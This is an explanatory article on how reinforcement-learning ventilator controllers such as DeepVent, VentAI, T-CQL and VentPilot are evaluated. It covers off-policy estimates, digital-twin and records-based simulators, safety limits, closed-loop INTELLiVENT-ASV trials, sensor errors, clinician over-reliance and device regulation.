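Software checks can't show whether a controller chooses well within its limits. The usual next step is fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates how patients would have done under a policy that nobody has used on them. Given a finished policy $\pi$, it trains a network on the recorded steps to match

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

and repeats this with the updated network until the values settle. The formula is the same as the Q-learning target, except that it uses the action the policy would choose instead of the one with the highest estimate. The policy's score is usually the average value of its choices in the patients' first recorded states. Kondrup and colleagues used this method because an earlier comparison on healthcare data had found it the most accurate of its kind.

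The method works as long as clinicians often did what the policy would do. The reward and the next state in the formula come from recorded data, but the value of the policy's action $\pi(s')$ is the network's estimate. If clinicians rarely took that action in state $s'$, the network has to extrapolate. This mismatch between the recorded choices and the policy's choices is a form of distribution shift.

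Suppose a policy chooses breaths of 12 ml/kg for patients with stiff lungs. In the records, only patients with healthy lungs got such large breaths, and 90% of them survived. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the network may estimate the value of this choice at 0.8 for patients with stiff lungs too. If only half of them would survive it, the true value is 0. If they make up a tenth of all patients, the error raises the policy's average score by 0.08, and the records contain no cases that could correct it.

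Checking whether the estimated benefit is believable can help find such errors. Yu and colleagues report an estimated mortality of 27% for clinicians and 16% for their own controller, T-CQL, a relative reduction of about 40%. The ARDS Network trial found that breaths of 6 ml/kg reduced mortality by 22% compared with breaths of 12 ml/kg. For the estimate to be right, T-CQL would have to reduce mortality by almost twice as much, even though the clinicians it was compared with mostly used moderate settings already.

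Another check is to score a network trained only to copy physicians' choices. Kondrup and colleagues' imitation network scored 0.572, compared with 0.502 for the physicians and 0.743 for DeepVent. They calculated the physicians' score directly from recorded outcomes and estimated the other two by fitted Q-evaluation. The imitation network may have done slightly better than the physicians because it didn't copy their unusual mistakes. But part of the 0.07 gap could come from the difference in scoring methods, in which case DeepVent's score would include the same error.

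DeepVent was trained with a discount factor of 0.75 per four-hour step, so at the first decision in a 72-hour episode, the reward for survival counts for less than 1% of its full value. The physicians' average of 0.502 would be impossible under that discount, so the evaluation must have used a factor much closer to 1. In effect, the controller was trained mostly on short-term changes but evaluated on 90-day survival.

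VentAI's developers used a different method, weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to the actual outcomes of recorded patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. This avoids some of the extrapolation, but few patients may have been treated similarly enough. A policy that chooses settings every four hours makes 18 decisions over 72 hours. If it picks a single action at each decision and has an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the clinicians each time, it would match all 18 decisions in about 44 of the 2,443 ventilation episodes in VentAI's test set. At 50% agreement, it would probably match all 18 in none of them. Developers can give partial credit for near matches, but the estimate may still depend mostly on a few patients.

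By this method, VentAI scored 83.3 and clinicians 51.1, on a scale where survival adds 100 points and death subtracts 100. Peine and colleagues also describe two patients who died, a 46-year-old with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old on a cardiac surgery unit. The estimated rewards for VentAI's settings in these cases were +96 and +98. Taken literally, these estimates mean that different ventilator settings would almost certainly have saved both patients, which supports Peine and colleagues' caution that such returns don't translate into exact mortality rates.

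Choosing the best of many candidates inflates scores further. VentAI was chosen from 500 models. If all 500 had a true score of 60, and random error with a standard deviation of 5 points affected each measured score, the best would still be expected to score about 75. Scoring the winner on new patients removes this bias, and VentAI scored 84.1 on records from other American hospitals. Many studies have been less careful. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the risk of overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations in earlier clinical work to the lack of a standard procedure.

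Records can also contain information that nobody had at the time. For example, a record may list a blood test result at 8:00, when the sample was drawn, even though the laboratory returned it at 9:30. A controller tested on that record would get the result 90 minutes before the physician did. Replaying the data in the order it reached the bedside avoids this.

### What "within safe ranges" measured

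Kondrup and colleagues reported that DeepVent recommended settings within safe ranges, and Peine and colleagues reported that VentAI avoided tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg. Each team counted how often its controller chose each range of values for each setting, then compared the counts with physicians' choices and clinical recommendations. Neither team applied the settings to real or simulated patients.

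How impressive such a count is depends on what the action space already ensures. A controller that chooses at random gives a useful baseline.

| Finding | Controller | Share of random choices that would qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tidal volume never above 15 ml/kg | VentAI | 86% (6 of 7 bins) |
| Most tidal volumes between 2.5 and 7.5 ml/kg | DeepVent | 29% (2 of 7 bins) |
| All tidal volumes between 3 and 12 ml/kg | IntelliLung | 100% |

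The first two findings are evidence of what the controllers had learned, because the controllers could have chosen larger breaths, but the third would not be. Kondrup and colleagues showed that larger breaths were possible with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a standard method with no penalty for unfamiliar actions, which often chose more than 15 ml/kg from the same bins. DeepVent's moderate volumes therefore came from its training, and nothing in the software would have stopped a retrained version from behaving like the DDQN.

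DeepVent's bins also don't line up with the recommended safe range of 4–8 ml/kg that Kondrup and colleagues cite. A choice in the bin from 2.5 to 5 or the bin from 7.5 to 10 could be inside or outside that range.

Judgments about safe PEEP levels can differ even between studies that use the same Boston database and similar bins. DeepVent mostly chose 0–5 cmH2O, which the DeepVent paper called safe because 5 is a common starting point and high PEEP can cause complications. VentAI chose levels below 5 about 27% less often than clinicians did and levels of 7–9 about 54% more often. The VentAI paper presented this as consistent with the evidence for higher PEEP in moderate and severe ARDS. Both choices are defensible for some patients, but counts over all patients can't show whether each patient got a suitable level.

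DeepVent's test on unusual patients has the same weakness. The team picked patients with at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1%, about a quarter of all patients, and found that the controller's choices for them closely resembled its choices for everyone else. They took this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean the controller didn't adapt to patients who needed different settings.

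### Ninety-eight digital twins

Yu and colleagues went further and tested their controllers on simulated patients. They trained the controllers on records of 11,585 patients, covering 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation divided into two-hour steps. Each action sets PEEP (6 levels), oxygen fraction (8), respiratory rate (7), inspiratory pressure (5) and the ratio of inspiratory to expiratory time (8), which gives the 13,440 combinations mentioned earlier.

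The 98 digital twins come from a simulator that calculates how gas moves through the airways, air sacs, blood and tissues. The team drew each twin's lung compliance, airway resistance, blood gases and other starting values from ranges calibrated on patients in Aachen, so each twin is a plausible patient but not necessarily a copy of a particular one. The controller picks settings, the simulator calculates the response with some random variation, and the cycle repeats.

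The targets were a blood oxygen pressure (PaO2) of at least 60 mmHg, a carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO2) of at most 60 mmHg and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH2O. T-CQL combines conservative Q-learning with a network that reads the patient's recent history. The team compared it with a DDQN, a batch-constrained controller (BCQ), a version of DeepVent and a policy drawn from the Boston clinicians' records.

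| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | All targets met | Equivalent number of twins | Driving pressure reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47.96% | 47 | 44.90% |
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.88% | 43 | 37.76% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.83% | 41 | 40.82% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.69% | 34 | 33.67% |
| DDQN | Excluded | 22.45% | 22 | 20.41% |

T-CQL succeeded on four more twins than the clinicians' policy. Both policies treated the same 98 twins, so only the twins on which their results differed help show which did better. In the best case for T-CQL, it succeeded on four where the clinicians' policy failed, and the reverse never happened. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even this would be weak evidence. If instead T-CQL alone succeeded on 12 twins and the clinicians' policy alone succeeded on 8, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the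 time. T-CQL's leads of 13 twins over DeepVent and 25 over the DDQN are much harder to explain by chance.

The whole-twin counts come from the published percentages, which are averages over five runs. The spread reported for clinicians, 0.15 percentage points, is too small to come from counts of whole twins, since each twin accounts for about one point. Yu and colleagues may have calculated the rates or the spreads differently, which is another reason not to rely on a gap of four twins.

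DeepVent scored higher than the clinicians on fitted Q-evaluation (0.79 against 0.46) but met the targets in nine fewer twins. If T-CQL is left out, ranking the controllers and clinicians by fitted Q-evaluation gives the exact reverse of ranking them by the number of twins that met the targets. Yu and colleagues conclude that evaluation on old records is unreliable for treatments that change over time.

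The two tests measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that fitted Q-evaluation was wrong. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a return based mainly on 90-day survival in Boston patients, while the other test checks blood gases and pressure in twins based on patients from Aachen. The two hospitals also differed in practice. Intensivists in Aachen chose a PEEP of 9–13 cmH2O more than half the time, while T-CQL and the Boston clinicians usually chose 5–10. Still, a controller that greatly improved survival would probably not do worse than clinicians at keeping oxygen, carbon dioxide and pressure acceptable. The twins are the better test of whether a controller can keep them acceptable, because the simulator can calculate the response to settings that no clinician used.

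### What the twins can and cannot establish

T-CQL, the best controller, met every target in 47 of the 98 twins (48%). Some of the other 51 may have been untreatable with any permitted combination of settings, so we can't judge whether 48% is good or bad without knowing how many twins were treatable. Trying every combination on every twin, as suggested earlier, would settle this with about 1.3 million simulations. If 60 twins were treatable, T-CQL's success rate among them would be 78% and the clinicians' 72%. If 90 were, the rates would be 52% and 48%, and T-CQL would have failed on 43 treatable twins.

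One of the three targets didn't need a learned controller, because in pressure control, deleting every combination of settings with a peak pressure above 35 cmH2O would guarantee it in the simulator. Reporting that target separately would show how much of the failure a hard limit could have prevented. Comparison with a controller that chose at random within the limits would be equally useful. The DDQN's 22 twins hint at how little the action space alone ensures.

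Meeting the targets doesn't make a treatment safe, either. They set no maximum for blood oxygen, no minimum for carbon dioxide and no limit on tidal volume. The 70 kg man in the earlier examples, with a compliance of 50, could meet all three targets on a PEEP of 5 cmH2O and a driving pressure of 26, which would give him 1,300 ml breaths. The targets also count a carbon dioxide pressure of 62 mmHg as a failure, although many physicians would accept it to protect the lungs. The figures for driving pressure are a partial safeguard, but they count even a small fall from the starting value.

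The comparison with clinicians is also limited because physicians didn't treat the twins themselves. The policy drawn from their records can't examine a patient or change its aims, so it probably does worse than a physician would. Yu and colleagues report the settings chosen in Aachen but no success rate for them.

A digital twin is most useful for finding failures. If a controller lets carbon dioxide climb in a simulated patient whose physiology the designers fully understand, it needs more work before clinical use. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the hazards that the simulator includes. The test measured gas exchange and pressure, but it did not cover lung injury developing over a week, a blocked tube or a patient breathing against the ventilator.

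### A simulator built from records

Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, built their simulator from hospital data, without equations for the lungs. The simulator finds the 100 recorded situations most similar to the patient's, keeps those in which clinicians took the same action as the controller, and predicts the patient's next state from how those patients changed. If none of the 100 involved that action, the simulator flags it as anomalous and stops.

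One advantage of the simulator over a neural network is that a physician can look up the cases behind each prediction. The flag is also a useful safety test. In one example, a controller cut oxygen from 90–100% to 35–40% while the patient's blood oxygen was low, and the simulator stopped it. Physicians' choices triggered the flag in 2–3% of the high-severity simulations, which gives an idea of how often it stops legitimate treatment.

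The controllers set only the oxygen fraction and the respiratory rate, and they succeeded if the patient met, for six hours in a row, guideline criteria for removing the breathing tube. Among the sickest patients, the physicians' policy succeeded in 39% of simulations and the DDQN in 95%. The DDQN also succeeded sooner, after an average of 16 hours instead of 55. The same method came last on Yu and colleagues' twins.

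| Method | Targets met on the twins | Tube-removal criteria met in the records-based simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' policy | 44% | 39% |
| BCQ | 42% | 94% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 35% | 95% |
| DDQN | 22% | 95% |

The second column is probably a poor measure of medical skill. A controller that only imitated physicians succeeded in 92% of simulations, so imitation accounts for 53 of the 56 percentage points that separate the DDQN from the physicians it learned from. The physicians' policy reproduces the variety of choices in the records, whereas an imitator tends to repeat the most common one. Repeating that choice helps because one criterion for success is that the oxygen fraction, which the controller sets itself, is at most 50%. If a varied policy went above 50% in one hour out of five, independently each hour, it would have a 26% chance of completing six acceptable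 hours in a row on any given attempt.

A simulator built from patient records can also confuse cause and effect. Clinicians usually lower oxygen when a patient is improving, so in the records, lower oxygen often precedes better readings. A simulator that copies this pattern can reward a controller for lowering oxygen in a patient who isn't improving. With only heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, age and sex to describe the patient, the simulator is unlikely to distinguish patients who are improving from those who aren't. Chang and Kuo acknowledge that the small set of variables limits the simulator's use. They also estimate that there are 50 trillion possible observations, compared with 368,169 in the training data.

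The benchmark revealed more when the training records came from different hospitals. The soft actor-critic method succeeded in 94% of high-severity simulations after training on Boston records. After training on records from other American hospitals, it succeeded in 7% and chose anomalous actions in 69%, a failure that a test at one hospital would not have shown. The other methods' results barely changed.

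### Agreement with recorded care

VentPilot, a controller published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, learned from recorded treatment and from intensivists' stated preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes its evaluation. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU developed the controller on 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Fitted Q-evaluation scored it higher than clinicians. In a separate comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

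This comparison has an advantage over a model's score because it uses the days that patients actually spent off the ventilator. But no one assigned patients to treatment that followed VentPilot, and clinicians may find it easier to follow standard advice when a patient is doing well.

Suppose that half the patients are easy cases with 20 ventilator-free days each and half are hard cases with 10, and that VentPilot's advice has no effect on either. If care resembles the advice in 80% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, the patients with similar care average 16.7 days and the rest 12.5, a difference of 4.2 days that the advice did not cause. The VentPilot team weighted patients to make the groups more alike, which corrects for differences that the records capture but not for what a physician saw at the bedside and never wrote down.

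Lee and colleagues, who penalised large breaths in their controller, evaluate policies by matching similar patients because they consider the usual estimates either too variable or too opaque. Physicians can inspect the comparison, but matching, like the usual estimates, has trouble with unrecorded differences between patients.

A gain in ventilator-free days also does not test the limits, because the average can improve even if one recommendation in ten thousand is dangerous. A reviewer would still need VentPilot's list of permitted settings, the corner checks and a count of its most extreme proposals.

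Nonalgorithmic also cites a review of digital twins for heart pumps that warns against testing a controller in the simulator used to optimise it, because the controller may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Yu and colleagues avoided this by training on hospital records and using the twins only for testing. Chang and Kuo trained their controllers on different patients from those whose records were used to build the simulator, but both sets of records reflect the same treatment habits.

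### Running silently on live data

Before anyone acts on its recommendations, the software can run on data from current patients with its output hidden from the treating staff. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a 2026 protocol for an observational study in several countries, plans a technical validation on live data. It treats agreement with clinicians as a point of reference, not as proof that a recommendation is correct or beneficial.

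Live data contain problems that researchers have usually cleaned out of old records, such as disconnected sensors, late laboratory results and missing heights. A silent run can show how often these problems leave the controller without a usable input, how often a limit changes the controller's proposal and how often no setting passes every rule. If limits change a large share of proposals, the controller probably doesn't suit the unit's patients, even though every final setting is in range.

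Rare failures take a long time to rule out. If a controller runs for 3,000 independent hours without proposing a plateau pressure above 30 cmH2O, the true rate could still be as high as one hour in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Hours from the same patient are not independent, so 3,000 hours from 30 patients are much weaker evidence. Clinicians still choose the settings during the test, so it does not show how a patient would have responded to the controller's choice.

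## Limits, alarms and clinicians at the bedside

Once staff begin to act on a controller's choices, its limits are one of several protections. The ventilator has its own pressure limit and alarms, a clinician can set tighter limits for a patient, and in an advisory system a clinician decides whether to make each change. These protections are most useful when they catch different mistakes.

IntelliLung's ranges allow a controller to propose a PEEP of 20 cmH2O with a driving pressure of 26 cmH2O, which gives a plateau pressure of 46 cmH2O. If a clinician has set the ventilator to apply at most 30 cmH2O, the patient won't get that pressure. The ventilator enforces this limit without using the patient's height or compliance, or anything from the controller.

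Other protections fail together because they use the same input. An overstated height, for example, raises every volume limit set in ml/kg, both in the controller and in the ventilator's volume alarm. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger. If it reads too high, a controller lowers the oxygen supply, and the low-oxygen alarm stays silent because it uses the same reading. Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), which covers a closed-loop mode, therefore requires staff to use monitoring that doesn't depend on the ventilator and to compare its readings with blood samples.

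### When advice becomes control

IntelliLung's hourly advice produces 480 recommendations a day in a unit with 20 ventilated patients, and staff could look at each one. INTELLiVENT-ASV can change its target for minute ventilation by up to 1% with every breath. At 15 breaths a minute, that allows 21,600 changes a day for one patient, too many for anyone to approve individually. Instead, the clinician sets targets and limits in advance and responds to alarms.

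Missing data also matter more in a closed loop. Advisory software that is missing a blood test result can show no recommendation, but a ventilator has to deliver the next breath at some setting.

Developers also cannot turn an hourly recommender into a closed loop by running it more often. Yousuf and colleagues merged their records into one-hour steps, often using the median of several measurements. Such records contain almost nothing about how patients respond in the first minutes after a change in settings. A policy trained on them but run every minute could raise PEEP several times before the first increase had taken full effect.

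### Closed loops that follow written rules

Adaptive support ventilation (ASV) and its extension INTELLiVENT-ASV adjust ventilator settings without a clinician approving each change. They follow rules that engineers wrote and don't learn from treatment records, so good results with these modes don't show that a learned controller would choose settings well. Their limits, alarms and fallbacks can still be used with a learned controller, because they don't depend on how the controller chooses a setting.

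In ASV, the clinician enters the patient's height and sex and sets PEEP, oxygen, a pressure limit and a target for minute ventilation. For adults, a target of 100% means 0.1 litres per minute for each kilogram of predicted weight. The ventilator then picks the combination of rate and tidal volume that should take the least work to breathe. Hamilton Medical's *ASV Quick Guide* (2014) gives the limits on that choice:

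- largest breath = (pressure limit − PEEP) × compliance, with a further cap from the high-volume alarm
- smallest breath = 4.4 ml/kg, twice the estimated volume that only fills the airways
- highest rate = target minute ventilation / smallest breath, or 20 / time constant in seconds if that is lower, and never above 60
- lowest rate = 5 breaths a minute for adults

The ventilator measures the time constant with each breath. The table applies these rules to the 70 kg man in the earlier examples, with a target of 100%, a pressure limit of 30 cmH2O, a PEEP of 5 and the volume alarm at 10 ml/kg.

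| | Normal lungs | Stiff lungs | Obstructed airways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance (ml/cmH2O) | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Time constant (seconds) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Smallest breath | 308 ml | 308 ml | 308 ml |
| Largest breath | 700 ml | 500 ml | 700 ml |
| Highest rate | 23 | 23 | 17 |

These limits adjust to the patient and are part of a product that hospitals have used for years. Stiff lungs lower the largest breath allowed, and slow emptying lowers the highest rate allowed, which reduces gas trapping. The volume alarm setting also limits breath size. ASV restricts its pressure to keep breaths below the setting, and the ventilator cuts off a mechanical breath that exceeds it by 50%. A nurse who raises the alarm threshold to stop nuisance alarms therefore also permits larger breaths.

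The limits are still loose by the standards of ARDS guidelines. The largest breath for the stiff lungs requires a driving pressure of 25 cmH2O, although the ventilator would normally choose a smaller breath. If the clinician selects "ARDS" as the patient's condition in INTELLiVENT-ASV, the starting pressure limit rises to 35 cmH2O, above the usual plateau ceiling of 30.

INTELLiVENT-ASV adds automatic control of the target minute ventilation, PEEP and oxygen. It uses the oximeter reading and end-tidal carbon dioxide, which is measured at the end of each exhaled breath. Clinicians can switch each of the three controls to manual.

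| Controlled quantity | Range under automatic control | What the clinician can limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target minute ventilation | 70–200% of normal | No separate limit, but pressure and volume limits still apply |
| PEEP | 5–24 cmH2O | Floor of 5–22, ceiling of 7–24 (15 unless changed) |
| Oxygen fraction | 21–100% | Floor of 21–30%, no ceiling |

For the 70 kg man, the target can vary from 4.9 to 14 litres per minute. IntelliLung's ranges allow 1.05 to 50.4 litres per minute in volume control, because they limit rate and volume separately. A designer could have a learned controller choose a minute ventilation in the same way, and use fixed rules to split it between rate and volume.

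### What happens at a limit

INTELLiVENT-ASV limits the speed of changes as well as their size. It raises oxygen by a tenth of the current value every 30 seconds but lowers it by only a twentieth every 60 seconds. Going from 40% to 100% takes about 5 minutes, and coming back takes about 18. PEEP moves by 1 cmH2O every 6 minutes, so a rise from 5 to 15 takes an hour. If the oximeter reading falls into an emergency zone, the ventilator skips the steps and gives 100% oxygen at once. This avoids the delay that Roggeveen and colleagues' one-step rule would cause when a patient suddenly gets worse.

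When PEEP, oxygen or minute ventilation reaches its upper limit and the patient still needs more, the controller stays at the limit and displays a low-priority alarm. That priority seems too low, since the controller can no longer correct the problem. Separate alarms for low blood oxygen and high carbon dioxide compensate for this if the sensors are accurate and staff have set those alarms sensibly.

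Enforcing a limit can be dangerous when the patient's current setting is already beyond it. Suppose a physician has set PEEP to 20 cmH2O by hand, and someone then switches on automatic control with the default ceiling of 15. The ventilator lowers PEEP by 1 cmH2O every 30 seconds and reaches 15 in two and a half minutes, instead of the half hour that an ordinary reduction would take. A lung that needed the higher pressure to stay open could collapse. A controller should prompt the clinician to confirm the ceiling before it makes such a change.

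### What the trials found

Early randomised studies of INTELLiVENT-ASV were short. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, a systematic review, lists two French crossover trials with 43 and 50 patients, who spent two hours in each mode. In a later crossover trial, *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, patients spent three hours in each mode, with a 30-minute break in between. Such trials can show how well a ventilator keeps oxygen on target, but they are far too short to show differences in lung injury or survival.

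The largest recent trial is ACTiVE, which Sinnige and colleagues published in JAMA as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned adults to INTELLiVENT-ASV or conventional ventilation within an hour of starting ventilation. Both groups followed the same kind of protocols for sedation and for getting patients off the ventilator. The analysis covered 1,201 of the 1,514 randomised patients. It excluded the other 313 because staff did not obtain written consent, according to The Bottom Line's review of the trial, *ACTiVE*, which also gives most of the detailed results.

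| Outcome | Closed loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median ventilator-free days by day 28 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severely low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Closed-loop ventilation did not increase ventilator-free days (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). Death rates were similar, though the confidence interval runs from a 14% lower to a 25% higher risk with the closed loop. Fewer patients in the closed-loop group had severely low oxygen or needed rescue treatment, which mostly meant being turned face down. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

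The comparison was demanding because the conventional group was treated carefully in units with a research interest in ventilation. Automation that matched that care would be useful in a hospital with fewer specialists. But staff experience may also have improved the closed loop's results. In a related crossover trial, *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, all the staff had extensive training in the automated mode.

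The Bottom Line concludes that ACTiVE establishes the safety of automated closed-loop modes. That is fair for common harms in the patients ACTiVE enrolled, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. Even if none of 602 patients had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. From bench tests, Hamilton Medical estimates the risk of a dangerous loss of carbon dioxide from a faulty sensor at one in a million patients. Confirming that figure clinically would take about three million patients without a single case.

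The results also depend on the limits set. The protocol for another trial, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, limits PEEP to 12 cmH2O and sets the minimum oxygen concentration at 30%. A hospital that uses the same software but raises the PEEP limit to 24 cmH2O is giving a different treatment from the one in that trial.

### Readings that mislead the controller

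ACTiVE excluded patients with unreliable oximetry, a body mass index above 40 or external lung support. One of the earlier trials excluded patients with abnormal forms of haemoglobin, which distort oximeter readings, or with air leaks from the lung. These exclusions protected the participants but also removed many of the patients in whom a closed loop is most likely to go wrong.

An oximeter can be wrong even when its signal looks normal. Sjoding and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter read 92–96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The standard target in ACTiVE was also 92–96%. A controller could hold the reading there all day, with every setting within its limits and no alarm sounding,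 while the patient was short of oxygen.

Hamilton Medical tells users not to automate PEEP or oxygen if oximeter readings differ from blood samples by more than 5 percentage points. For smaller differences, the clinician can shift the target. Both remedies require a blood sample, and neither helps if the error changes before the next sample.

Software can detect a loose oximeter when the signal becomes poor. A partly dislodged clip that still gives a plausible number is more dangerous because it is harder to detect. Software can check the oximeter against other measurements, such as by comparing its pulse rate with the heart monitor's, but it will miss some errors.

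If exhaled gas leaks around the breathing tube, less of it reaches the sensor, and the carbon dioxide reading may be too low. INTELLiVENT-ASV would then reduce ventilation in a patient who needs more. It rejects readings below 10 mmHg as unreliable, but it accepts a reading of 30 mmHg when the true value is 50. Hamilton Medical rules out automatic control of ventilation when there is a large leak.

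The lower limit on minute ventilation helps in this case. If the 70 kg man needs 7 litres per minute to keep his carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, a false low reading can reduce his target to no less than 4.9 litres per minute. His carbon dioxide would then rise to about 57 mmHg if the wasted share of each breath stayed the same. That is undesirable but rarely fatal, except perhaps in a patient with a brain injury.

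Laboratory values go out of date. Blood normally contains slightly more carbon dioxide than the end-tidal reading indicates, and lung disease widens the gap. Suppose the reading is 45 mmHg, the blood value is 55 and the physician wants to bring the blood value down to 45. Following Hamilton Medical's instructions, the physician shifts the middle of the target range down by 10, to 35. If the lungs recover and the gap shrinks from 10 to 4, the same target gives a blood value of 39, so the patient gets too much ventilation. If a blood clot in the lungs widens the gap to 20, the blood value climbs back to 55.

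IntelliLung relies on blood tests more directly, because acidity and blood gases are among its inputs. Its software should withhold advice once an important value is older than a limit that clinicians have to set, counting from when the blood was drawn. A four-hour-old result may be fine for a stable patient but far too old after a collapse.

A patient who fights the ventilator poses a different problem, because the controller may respond to correct readings as if they had another cause. When a patient triggers at least five breaths in a row, INTELLiVENT-ASV normally adjusts ventilation by breathing rate. If its target rate is 15 and the minute ventilation target is 100%, it accepts rates from 17 to 25. Above 25, it increases support on the assumption that the patient is tiring. Pain, fear or a full bladder can also make someone breathe fast, and more support does not treat these. Hamilton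 Medical advises looking for causes such as fever, sepsis or acidosis when the required ventilation gets very high.

### Falling back and handing over

A controller needs a fallback for when it detects a bad input. After 30 seconds of poor carbon dioxide signal, INTELLiVENT-ASV stops adjusting its target automatically, raises a medium-priority alarm and continues as ordinary ASV. It keeps the last target, or raises it to 100% if it was lower. The increase makes sense because a low target may have suited a patient who was breathing well, and the ventilator can no longer check whether this is still true.

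The fallback for oxygen is less cautious. If the oximeter signal fails, PEEP and oxygen stay where they are, and the emergency jump to 100% is disabled because it needs the same signal. If the controller had just lowered a patient's oxygen to 25%, it would stay there until someone responded to the alarm. Raising oxygen moderately for those few minutes would do little harm to most patients and could prevent serious harm to some.

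A learned controller's fallback should be simpler than the controller and should not use the suspect input. Continuing at the current settings is reasonable during a short sensor fault in a stable patient. For a longer fault, switching to a mode such as ASV is better because it still responds to changes in the lungs. An advisory system can stop giving advice, but it must also remove its previous recommendation from the screen, or a nurse may act on advice from an hour ago.

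A controller also needs rules for restarting. After a disconnection of up to five minutes, INTELLiVENT-ASV waits 10 breaths before it resumes adjusting the ventilation target. After a longer disconnection, it waits two minutes and ASV measures the lungs again. Without these pauses, the controller would react to the disturbance caused by the disconnection.

Staff can also apply old settings to the wrong patient by selecting "Last patient" when they start the ventilator, which restores the previous patient's height, sex, alarm limits and controls. If a woman with a predicted weight of 47.9 kg is ventilated with the 70 kg man's data, her smallest breath is 6.4 ml/kg instead of 4.4 ml/kg, and her volume alarm is set at 700 ml, which is 14.6 ml/kg for her.

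Staff must also be able to see whether each setting is under automatic or manual control. Hamilton Medical's manual describes an operator who selects automatic control, forgets to confirm it and assumes that the ventilator is making adjustments. To prevent this, the screen shows rotating blue symbols around automatic controls, grey circles around manual ones and solid red circles around frozen ones. The manual justifies the remaining risks partly on the grounds that a qualified professional is always available to intervene. That assumption may be least reliable on a busy night, when automation is most attractive.

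### Does a permitted setting look like an approved one?

A physician who knows that a system can recommend only "safe" settings may check its advice less carefully. The physician remains responsible for the decision, but that doesn't make them better at noticing mistakes.

An experiment on a related task suggests that the worry is justified. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their accuracy was 73.0% without help. Advice from a standard AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this drop in accuracy. CORDIS reports that the IntelliLung project is building explanations into its system, and this result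 is a reason to test whether they help staff reject bad advice.

The experiment tested diagnosis on a screen, where feedback is slower than at a ventilator. If a recommended setting makes blood oxygen fall, the physician sees the drop within minutes and can undo the change. Overstretching the lung usually gives no such warning, so trusting the recommendations too much is most dangerous for tidal volume and driving pressure.

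Clinicians' authority to reject a suggestion, which IntelliLung gives them, also matters more when it is easy to use. A screen could show the likely plateau pressure and tidal volume in ml/kg next to each suggestion, and avoid calling a setting "safe" when it is only permitted. A hospital could also include a few bad but in-range recommendations in simulator training and count how many its staff accept.

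### What device rules require

Device rules mostly require manufacturers to justify their limits and don't prescribe clinical ranges. ISO 80601-2-12, the international standard for critical care ventilators, does set one limit, requiring a protective device to keep airway pressure from exceeding about 125 cmH2O even after a single fault. This limit guards against extreme malfunction, but it is about four times the usual limit on plateau pressure, so it can't replace a limit that suits the patient.

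IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. It requires a manufacturer to specify how the whole control loop should behave, including its response to disturbances and its fallback mode, and to test that it behaves that way. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 final guidance on the same subject recommends analysing sensor faults, variation between patients, fallback modes and over-reliance by users. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to explain why.

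INTELLiVENT-ASV entered the FDA's Breakthrough Device Program in 2020, as Hamilton Medical (2020) announced. The programme speeds up development and review so that patients get promising devices sooner, but entry does not authorise a device's sale.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. INTELLiVENT-ASV carries the European conformity mark under this regulation. Software that only advises is classified by the worst harm a wrong decision could cause, and it is also class III if that harm is death or irreversible deterioration. Leaving the decision to a physician therefore doesn't guarantee lighter regulation. Yousuf and colleagues expect that their algorithm may count as a medical device and plan their trials accordingly.

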